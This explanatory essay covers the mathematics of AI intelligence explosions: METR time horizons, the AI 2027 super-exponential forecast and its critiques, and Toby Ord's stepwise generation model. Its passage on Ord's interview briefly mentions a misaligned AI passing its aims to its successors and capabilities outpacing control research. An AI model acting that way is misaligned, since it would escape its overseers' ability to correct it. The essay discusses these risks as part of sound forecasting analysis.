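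But growth may not have settled, because a loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through this speed on the way up. To distinguish the two cases, METR would need to know whether the pace would keep rising with outside inputs held fixed, and one comparison between two periods cannot show that. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

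Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the METR result and argues that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics in which AI has recently advanced fastest. Laboratories want methods that work, even without a theory to explain them, so persistent attempts at well-defined problems can get them far. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Reaching that finite level by then requires neither a singularity nor an r that stays above 1 indefinitely.

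### What a local value of r leaves open

Every estimate of r comes from a limited range of efficiency. As one measure of efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, while a singularity needs infinitely many.

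Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the loop to vary, with "growth spurts" when AI is good at improving one part of the process. A spurt ends when the parts AI can't improve become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Some parts also have limits. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can double its efficiency only once.

The number of doublings left before software reaches its limits therefore matters as much as r. Ord notes that Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a workforce in which AI's share rises gradually as it becomes more efficient. That makes the start of the acceleration more realistic, but the size of the acceleration still depends on where the improvements stop. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, progress is 1.8 times as fast after 10 doublings, 3.2 times as fast after 20 and about 10 times as fast after 40. If the limit is 10 doublings away, efficiency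 rises a thousandfold but progress accelerates only modestly, even with a measured r above 1.

A low estimate of the feedback loop's strength today doesn't rule out a singularity, because the loop can get stronger as AI takes over more of the research and could later cross the threshold.

Even an r that stayed above 1 at every level of efficiency would not be enough for a singularity. On Kurzweil's curve, the measured exponent is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1, but there is no singularity because the exponent approaches 1 as A rises. Suppose researchers measure r = 1.2 with λ = 0.5, which gives an exponent of 1.083. That value fits a hyperbola, but it also fits Kurzweil's curve where log A is 12. From there, the next 20 doublings take 12.2 times as long as the first of them on the hyperbola, and 13.7 times as long on Kurzweil's curve. The hyperbola reaches its singularity after 17.8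 times the length of its first doubling, while Kurzweil's curve never reaches one.

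## AI 2027 and task horizons that reach infinity

A widely read 2025 forecast extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, rather than software efficiency. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which that length becomes infinite in less than four years. The forecast was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

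### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where they timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, though the AI may finish them in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because it requires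 a higher success rate.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. But the new tasks took people at most 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR warned against using them to estimate longer horizons.

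METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. The same day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

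How fast the horizons grow is more certain than how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

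Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, which they defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods starts from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, METR's value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

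Eli Lifland gave exponential and super-exponential growth a 45 per cent chance each. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50 and 40 per cent, and both left 10 per cent for slower growth. On the super-exponential curve, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". Their median estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

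The total stays below 45 months however many doublings it includes, and the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. After t months, the horizon is

H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

This is the solution of the growth equation with p of about 1.15.

If the horizon starts at one hour instead, it reaches a working month of 167 hours after about 7.4 doublings. That takes 24 months on this curve and 33 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months. The table below uses the forecast's starting value of 15 minutes.

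| 80% horizon, in working time | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 28 | 42 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder) | 10.0 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 41 | 104 |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | 45 | Never |

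The forecast never uses the infinite part of the curve, because each simulation stops extending the horizon at a finite threshold. It then adds some time for making the AI cheap and fast enough. On the median figures, reaching even Lifland's demanding threshold takes only about 16 doublings.

The 10 per cent reduction in each doubling time reflects a guess by Lifland and Jurkovic that long tasks need few skills beyond those that shorter tasks need. They suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each of those jumps is between five and six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so a 10 per cent reduction per doubling roughly matches the guess. They modelled the effect of AI improving itself separately and applied it to all their curves, so even their "exponential" option ends up faster than exponential. Even without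 that effect, the horizon on the curve with the 10 per cent reduction would reach infinity in finite time.

### The dispute over the curve

The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It points out that the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, or 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the starting horizon has no effect on it. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. On the curve above, the horizon takes 36 doublings and 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then about one more month to reach infinity.

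The forecasters argued in their December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the growth equation, this means keeping k fixed. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and the horizon would take about 159 years to reach 15 minutes.

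That seems a good answer to the nanosecond test, because the test changes the growth law as well as the starting point. But the threshold still has little effect on the super-exponential forecast. Raising it from 10 years to 1,200 years delays that forecast by only four months, compared with 31 months at a constant doubling time. Accepting the super-exponential curve therefore settles most of the question of when a superhuman coder will arrive.

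So the shape of the curve needs strong evidence, and titotal showed how little METR's 11 data points could provide. He fitted them with the forecasters' curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 8.4 per cent less time than the last, and with another curve he called "quadexp". Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first predicted an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

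The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They also fixed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which made their forecast about nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029. But he kept the super-exponential curve and said he should have given it more than 45 per cent weight.

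### How the forecasters revised the model

AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts less weight on dates and more on inputs. It uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and an automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In this model, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller multiplication of effective compute than the last. The forecasters' median estimate for this reduction was 8 per cent per doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the horizon would become infinite after a finite increase in effective compute. If the first doubling took a threefold increase, for example, the total increase would be about 920,000-fold.

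The model's designers wrote that the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", but they let users choose an exponential instead. Intelligence itself stays finite in the model. In the last stage, after AI has taken over all AI research, capability levels off at the limits of intelligence.

They revised their forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

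By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the horizon as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and that people disagreed strongly about how super-exponential the trend should be, which could lead to vastly different predictions. They came to favour coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, with AI revenue as another alternative.

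The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect that an AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They changed their minds because of the pace of research at one company, so the new forecast could hold even if the super-exponential horizon curve is wrong.

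Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind are far too aggressive. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than in a benchmark. The 80 per cent success horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the original AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but a benchmark of clearly defined tasks cannot provide this kind of evidence.

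### What an infinite horizon would mean

titotal took an infinite horizon literally, as a task that would take a person an infinite amount of time, and thought the idea unreasonable. On METR's definition it means something less strange, which is that the AI's success rate never falls below the required level, however long the task. The AI would not have to complete an infinitely long task.

In their reply to titotal, the forecasters argued that a superintelligence would probably meet this condition. METR measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that does better than people at every length need not start failing at any length. Their example was a human coder working 100 times as fast as normal. If the coder could make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise a success, a 2 per cent chance per attempt would give an overall chance of about 87 per cent. The argument is plausible,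 but it depends on recognising success, which is hardest in the open-ended work where models are weakest. It is also weak evidence about how the horizon is growing today, and the forecasters admit that the horizon could grow almost exponentially until AI is close to superintelligence.

An AI can have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable. Suppose it completes 95 per cent of one-minute tasks, and its odds of success fall by about 10 per cent each time the task length doubles. Its 80 per cent horizon is then about five working months. If developers halve that rate of decline, the horizon rises to about 20,000 working years, and if they remove the decline altogether, it becomes infinite. With these two changes, the AI's success rate on month-long tasks rises only from 83 to 91 and then 95 per cent, and the AI still fails one in 20 one-minute tasks.

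Ord compares the time horizon with mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If a system's error rate falls steadily to zero, its mean time between failures rises to infinity on the day reliability reaches 100 per cent. He thinks that day could arrive. On a plot of reliability, the same progress is an ordinary line reaching its maximum, so the infinity comes from the choice of measure. If the error rate instead kept halving at regular intervals, reliability would never quite reach 100 per cent, and the mean time between failures would grow exponentially forever.

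Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre.

Time horizons could therefore reach infinity on the predicted date, with the growth law holding until then. Whether an infinite value is physically possible depends on what the quantity measures, which also answers a physicist's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that super-exponential trends are "unphysical".

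### When a change of scale removes the singularity

The next table shows the AI 2027 curve on three scales. The last column assumes that METR's S-shaped curve stays as steep as in METR's 2025 data, where the 80 per cent horizon is one fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

| Months | 80% horizon, in working time | Doublings so far | Success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 1.5% |
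| 15 | 3.6 hours | 3.8 | 13% |
| 30 | 2.1 months | 10.4 | 88% |
| 40 | 237 years | 20.9 | 99.97% |
| 44 | 9.4 million years | 36.1 | 99.999997% |
| 45 | Infinite | Infinite | 100% |

The number of doublings is the logarithm of the horizon, so it also has a singularity at 45 months. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the singularity disappears on that scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures never creates or removes a singularity, but switching to a measure with a maximum removes it, and switching back creates one, as Hutter's rescaled chess scores did.

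Even similar measures can disagree about whether growth is accelerating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI whose skill improved steadily would pass through the easy range quickly, so the doubling time of its time horizon would appear to shrink and then lengthen again. If difficulty kept rising with the logarithm for much longer tasks, Fithian's scale would be similar to METR's in Ord's sense, and any singularity on METR's scale would also appear on Fithian's.

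In their reply to titotal, the AI 2027 forecasters predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, while the time horizon would go to infinity. The index would still be finite when the horizon became infinite, and it could continue to rise.

Ord makes the same point about effective compute. Even an unlimited amount might not make AI good at work that algorithms can't score, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers a computer can check. If effective compute became infinite, a broad measure of intelligence could still be finite, and AI could still be worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

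But an infinity isn't always acceptable just because it can be restated on a finite scale. The end point must also describe something that could exist. For example, a computer's speed can be restated as its time per operation, which falls to zero as speed goes to infinity, but no computer could take zero time per operation. By contrast, a system that makes no errors on a certain kind of task could exist, so an infinite mean time between failures is acceptable.

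The time horizon also measures duration, not speed. Ord therefore doubts that a rapidly rising horizon would bring generation times rapidly towards zero. An AI that could complete tasks of any length might still need months to train its successor.

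## Toby Ord's stepwise model: when infinitely many generations are required

In the continuous growth equation, every gain speeds up research immediately, so the equation doesn't fit an AI that needs months to train its successor. In August 2026, Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, built a model in which each round of improvement takes time. AI can improve its successors by, for example, designing better chips, making the next training run more efficient or fine-tuning its own weights (the numbers that training sets). None of these happens instantly, so capability rises in steps.

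Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to make each trip, so the volume rises in steps. Engineers can usually use a continuous model anyway because the steps are so short, but a trip around the AI loop may take months or years.

### Why steps of equal length never reach infinity

Let Aₙ be capability after n generations. In place of dA/dt = f(A), Ord starts with a difference equation:

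Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here f gives the gain from a whole generation. If every generation takes one month, no choice of f can produce a singularity. Only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to a capability that was already finite, so capability is still finite on that date.

The table uses f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1. Its last column divides the month by the number of doublings the generation produced.

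| Months | Capability | Average doubling time in the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 30 days |
| 2 | 6 | 19 days |
| 3 | 42 | 11 days |
| 4 | 1,806 | 5.6 days |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 2.8 days |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.4 days |
| 12 | 6 × 10^833 | 32 minutes |

If we instead use the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting level and time measured in months, the singularity comes after one month. By then, the stepwise loop has only just reached a level of 2.

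The two models differ in when researchers can use each gain. On the continuous curve, capability climbs from 1,806 to 3.3 million in 24 minutes, because every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In the stepwise model, a system with a capability of 1,806 does all the work for a month, and its improvements are used only at the end. Ord compares this difference to compound interest. A singularity requires growth to compound infinitely many times before a fixed date, but monthly generations compound only once a month.

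A steeper f makes the numbers larger, but they are still finite. With f(A) = e^A and the same start, capability is about 3 × 10^19 after three generations and has more than 10^19 digits after four.

Shorter steps bring the stepwise and continuous models closer together at finite levels of capability. Suppose capability A starts at 1, and each generation takes a day and adds one thirtieth of A². On day 30, when the continuous curve reaches its singularity, capability in the stepwise model is only about 12.6, but it passes a million on day 37. A forecast of a million-fold rise based on the continuous equation would therefore be a week early, even though capability in the stepwise model never becomes infinite.

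Jafari and colleagues obtain their continuous equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero, with the gain from each update shrinking in proportion. Their proof that an exponent above 1 produces a singularity therefore assumes arbitrarily short steps. They intend to transfer results between the stepwise and continuous versions. A proof that capability stays finite can carry over, but a proof of a singularity cannot if the steps have a fixed length.

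### Doubling times can shrink towards zero without a singularity

In the table, the average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one month. Ord connects the two with a formula:

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

Tₙ is the time the nth generation takes, and the logarithm is the number of capability doublings it produces. A generation that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. The doubling time may therefore fall because generations are getting shorter, or only because each one is achieving more.

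The monthly loop falls just short of a singularity. After N doublings, the next one takes between 1/N and 2/N months. These times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Capability grows as a double exponential, much as it does on Kurzweil's curve.

Ord therefore considers a shrinking doubling time a useful sign of super-exponential growth, and he thinks the generation time determines whether a singularity is possible.

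### The theorem

Now let each generation have its own duration. The nth generation finishes at

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Let gₙ be the gain it produces, which is positive and finite. Ord proves that the loop has a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … have an infinite sum.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages. The second is the boundlessness condition.

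The two conditions are enough. Because the gains have no finite total, capability passes any given level after a finite number of generations. Those generations take less time than the whole infinite sequence, which itself takes a finite time. Capability therefore passes each level before the date when that total time has elapsed.

Each condition is also necessary. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability cannot exceed its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many generations.

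In a stepwise model with finite gains, a singularity at t* requires infinitely many generations before t*. These generations are actual rounds of improvement, not just doublings on a chart. Finitely many generations are enough to pass any particular level.

The gains don't have to grow, since adding 1 each time is enough if generations shorten quickly. If f is continuous and always above zero, the second condition holds automatically. Capability could level off at some height only if the gains shrank to zero as it approached that height, but f is positive there. Whether there is a singularity then depends only on the generation times.

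Ord explains the result using the slope of a staircase. Slope is rise divided by run, and a singularity needs the average slope to become infinitely steep within a finite time. Steps of constant height can achieve this if their run shrinks quickly enough, but steps with a fixed run can't, even if each is taller than the last.

The theorem treats gains and generation times as separate lists, so even enormous gains can't produce a singularity if the generations shorten too slowly. In a laboratory the two would probably be linked, because more capable researchers should finish the next system sooner. Suppose each generation takes 1/A months, where A is capability when it begins, and A starts at 1. If every generation adds 1 to A, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity. If every generation increases A by 10 per cent, each takes about 9 per cent less time than the last,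 and infinitely many fit into 11 months. Larger gains can therefore produce a singularity, but only by shortening later generations.

### A slow singularity and a fast finite rise

A loop can meet both conditions and still gain very little capability for almost all of the time before the singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n² months and adds 1/n to capability, the gains sum to infinity while the times sum to π²/6 months, so the singularity comes after about 1.645 months, or 50 days.

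A total gain of 10 takes 12,367 generations. The last one takes about 17 milliseconds and ends three and a half minutes before t*. A total gain of 20 takes more than 272 million generations and is reached about ten milliseconds before t*. Reaching any higher level requires the law to keep holding after that point.

The monthly loop with f(A) = A² has no singularity, but gains 10 trillion in six months. If every generation in both loops had to take at least a day, the monthly loop would be unaffected, but the other loop would lose its singularity and gain only about 6.4 in a year.

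This comparison uses the same scale for both loops. A gain of 10 on a logarithmic scale could be a very large change, so the theorem can't show that a singular loop is harmless either. It doesn't determine how much capability rises by a date people care about.

Ord similarly argues that faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, which would be hard to manage even if the curve were a straight line.

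In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said an intelligence explosion was unlikely but credible. He thought the exact shape of the curve might not matter if capability soon reached a maximum. For exponential growth, whether the doubling time is a week or a decade is "a big deal", but he said theoretical analysis often reveals little about the doubling time.

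The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reports that Ord sees at least four kinds of danger even in a temporary acceleration. Capabilities could advance faster than the research needed to control them. A misaligned AI could pass its aims on to its successors. Society could lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. The leading company could pull so far ahead that nobody else could catch up. None of these dangers requires infinitely many generations. For example, a misaligned AI could pass on its aims in a single generation.

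### How quickly generations must shorten

Suppose the nth generation of machines does research n times as fast as the first, and every generation requires the same amount of work. The generation times are then proportional to 1/n, so they shrink too slowly for a singularity because their sum is infinite. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the sum is finite. Ord credits Moravec with finding the boundary between these cases.

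It lies along a family of ever closer approximations. Each of these generation times shrinks slightly too slowly:

- 1/n
- 1/(n log n)
- 1/(n log n log log n)

The list continues with further logarithms. In each case, raising the last factor in the denominator to any power above 1 makes the sum finite. The terms must start at an n large enough for all the logarithms to be positive. The boundary in the continuous model follows the same pattern.

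The table gives the total time in months for several rules. The rules with logarithms start at n = 2.

| Generation time | First 10 generations | First million | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.93 | 14.4 | Infinite |
| 1/n^1.01 | 2.90 | 13.5 | 100.6 |
| 1/(n log n) | 1.69 | 3.42 | Infinite |
| 1/(n(log n)²) | 1.70 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

A sum that grows without limit can still grow very slowly. With generation times of 1/(n log n) months, the total passes ten months only after about 10^4,321 generations, far more than any physical process could complete.

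The same family marks the boundary for gains, but here the sum must diverge. Gains of 1/n or 1/(n log n) eventually take capability past every level, while gains of 1/(n(log n)²) do not.

Ord combines the two boundaries in two extreme examples. In the first, the generation time is 1/n and each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials, but there is no singularity. In the second, the generation time is 1/n^1.01 and the gain is only 1/n, yet there is a singularity. The theorem classifies both loops correctly, but the first is more concerning over the next few years.

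### Why past generations cannot settle the question

After ten generations, the two rules with logarithms have taken 1.69 and 1.70 months. A laboratory with perfect records could distinguish them from the individual generation times, but real research schedules are much too irregular for that. The rules 1/n and 1/n^1.01 are even harder to tell apart, because their generation times differ by less than 5 per cent at the hundredth generation and by only 13 per cent at the millionth. At the millionth generation, the singular loop, which follows 1/n^1.01, is still 87 months from its singularity.

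Even a perfect record of completed generations can't show whether a singularity will occur, because whether the generation times have a finite sum depends on the infinitely many generations still to come. Changing the first million times can change the value of a finite sum, but not whether the sum is finite. After the record ends, generations might start halving in length, which would produce a singularity, or stop getting shorter, which would rule one out.

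The size of the gains raises the same difficulty. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring the growth exponent from data. They would treat a value above 1 over a sustained period, while resources aren't limiting growth, as evidence of the kind of feedback that leads to a singularity. Ord agrees that this is evidence but considers it limited, because stronger growth elsewhere can offset weak growth at some levels.

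Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, capability follows e^(0.05t²), which rises about 1,300-fold in a year but never has a singularity. Someone used to power-law models might mistake this growth for a hyperbola approaching its t*.

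Ord also recommends looking at how the exponent is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Those reports could improve forecasts for the next few generations, but they couldn't confirm a singularity. Good evidence that generation times can't fall below some minimum would rule one out, whatever the reports showed.

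One could reasonably object that this way of dividing growth laws depends on an infinite future that real systems may never have. Ord replies that computer scientists find it useful to classify algorithms by how their running times grow as inputs get larger without limit, even though every real input is finite. He hopes that dividing growth laws this way is useful too, but accepts that it may not be.

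### Delays without steps

Capability doesn't have to jump for these results to hold. Ord also describes a smooth version, in which the speed of progress depends on what capability was T months ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed delay of T months, the equation can be solved one T-month interval at a time. Progress during the first interval depends only on capability before the start, which was finite, so capability can rise only by a finite amount. Progress during each later interval depends only on the interval before it, so the rise is again finite. Only finitely many intervals begin before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date.

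With f(A) = A², a delay of one month and a capability of 1 until the start, capability reaches 2, 4.3, 13 and about 78 after one, two, three and four months. In the stepwise model, it would reach 1,806 after four months. Capability rises more slowly here because research benefits from the previous month's gain gradually instead of all at once. Growth is still super-exponential, with no singularity.

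A singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough as t* approaches. Ord prefers the stepwise version because it is easier to work with and represents each trip around the loop separately. The delayed version is useful for answering critics who think AI research is too continuous to divide into generations, because it has no generations and a fixed delay still rules out a singularity.

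### When the waiting times are random

Research projects often finish early or late. Ord's first condition has a long-established counterpart for random waiting times, which comes from William Feller's work on pure birth processes. In such a process, a population starts with one member and grows by one at a time. When it has n members, the average wait for the next birth is mₙ. The waits are independent, and the chance of a birth in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the current wait has lasted.

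Probabilists call it an explosion when the population makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. This happens with probability 1 if the sum m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + … is finite and with probability 0 if it is infinite.

One direction is simple. If the average waits have a finite sum, then the total wait S has a finite average, so S can't be infinite with any positive probability. The other direction needs more care, because a random quantity can always be finite and still have an infinite average. For waits of this kind, the average value of e^(−S) is

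1/(1 + m₁) × 1/(1 + m₂) × 1/(1 + m₃) × …

If the average waits have an infinite sum, this product is zero. Since e^(−S) is never negative, its average can be zero only if e^(−S) is zero with probability 1, which means that S is infinite with probability 1.

If each member gives birth once a month on average, the average wait for the next birth in a population of n is 1/n months. The population then grows exponentially on average and never explodes. If each member's birth rate also rises in proportion to the population, as in Kremer's loop of people and ideas, the average wait is 1/n² months. An explosion is then certain, after 1.645 months on average, the same as for the fixed waits in the earlier example.

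The explosion is far more certain than its date, which has a standard deviation of just over one month. The first wait accounts for 92 per cent of the variance. If AI progress resembled this process, most of the uncertainty about t* would come from the earliest and slowest steps, and little would remain once the population was large.

Each step here is a birth, not a generation. If every existing member is equally likely to be the parent of the next one, the millionth member is on average only about 14 generations removed from the first. Counting individual improvements could similarly overstate how many times the results had fed back into research.

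The test also depends on what is assumed about the waits. Suppose the nth wait is usually 1/n² months, but has a 1/n² chance of lasting n months instead. The rare delays add 1/n to each average wait, so the sum of the averages is infinite. But with probability 1 only finitely many of those delays occur, so the total wait is finite and the process explodes. Average durations alone could therefore give the wrong answer for research projects with occasional long setbacks. A fixed minimum wait above zero would still rule out an explosion, as it does in Ord's model.

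### Does AI research come in generations?

The first assumption to question is that every gain is finite. This seems safe for computing speed or the number of artificial researchers, because no finite change to a finite system makes either infinite, but it is less safe for measures such as the mean time between failures. If a program has five faults and engineers fix one in each generation, its mean time between failures becomes infinite after five generations. An infinite score therefore doesn't always require infinitely many steps, although this example isn't a singularity in Ord's sense, since the measure jumps to infinity without first exceeding every finite level.

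Another assumption is that there is a single loop, with one generation following another, but companies run many projects at once. If thirty teams each complete a project every month and start a day apart, the company gets a new improvement every day, but each improvement still takes a month to contribute to another. Adding teams makes improvements more frequent but doesn't shorten the time from one generation to the next.

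The fixed-step result still holds when projects overlap. If every project takes at least a month, any project that finishes during a given month began before that month. A finite number of researchers started these projects, using systems of finite capability, so the month's total gain is finite. This is true even if the number of teams grows with capability, because that number is still finite at the start of each month.

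The loops may also run at very different speeds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, from training new models, and chip production has the longest, from building new factories. If each trip around the chip production loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many trips can finish before any given date, and the supply of chips will still be finite then. A singularity would therefore require the faster loops to keep improving without limit on a finite supply of chips.

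The economists' two-loop example therefore no longer has a singularity if new revenue takes at least a month to become new compute, because its software loop is too weak to produce one with finite compute. Growth could still accelerate enormously, but each further acceleration would have to wait for more chips.

The model's least realistic assumption is that nobody benefits from a generation until it is complete. Engineers can use a better training method or faster code before the next model is ready. Ord recognises that some feedback loops have no clear generations of AI systems, and he also uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around those loops once. If partial results speed up the rest of a project, the relevant generation time is the shorter time between one partial result and the next.

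Even a little immediate feedback would matter in theory. Return to the delayed equation with f(A) = A² and a delay of one month, which has no singularity. Now let 1 per cent of the feedback act without any delay:

dA/dt = 0.99 × A(t − 1)² + 0.01 × A(t)²

Capability always rises at least as fast as 0.01A², so it must reach a singularity within 100 months. The delayed feedback raises capability early on, which brings that date forward to within six months. Showing that most research takes a long time therefore doesn't rule out a singularity.

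Any real improvement takes some time to feed back, since someone or something has to find it, put it into use and obtain the next result. The strongest version of Ord's argument requires only that every route by which one improvement can contribute to another takes at least some fixed amount of time, whether or not the improvements fall into separate generations. Such a minimum, even a microsecond, would rule out a singularity, although one that short would hardly affect a forecast of a million-fold rise.

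## Whether the infinity is potential or actual

Ord's theorem requires infinitely many generations before t*, but it can't show whether anything could complete infinitely many acts. Philosophers have argued about that since the fifth century BC, when Zeno of Elea claimed that a runner can never finish a race. The runner has to cover half the course, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so Zeno concluded that motion is impossible.

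A steady runner who finishes the course in one unit of time passes Zeno's marks at times 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, the same times at which capability reaches 2, 4 and 8 in the p = 2 example.

### Aristotle's distinction and his two answers to Zeno

In *Physics*, Aristotle thought it impossible to reject the infinite altogether, because otherwise time would have a beginning and an end, and numbers would run out. But he also argued that no infinite thing exists as a finished whole. He resolved the conflict by saying that the infinite exists only potentially, not fully, in that "one thing is always being taken after another" and each thing taken is finite.

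This is an unusual kind of potential. Bronze is potentially a statue, and a sculptor can make the whole statue, but nobody can ever produce the whole of a potential infinity. As Carter (2018) explains, Aristotle compared the infinite with a day or the Olympic games, which are always in the process of happening. (*Aristotle's Actual Infinities* questions the common story that he rejected actual infinities of every kind.)

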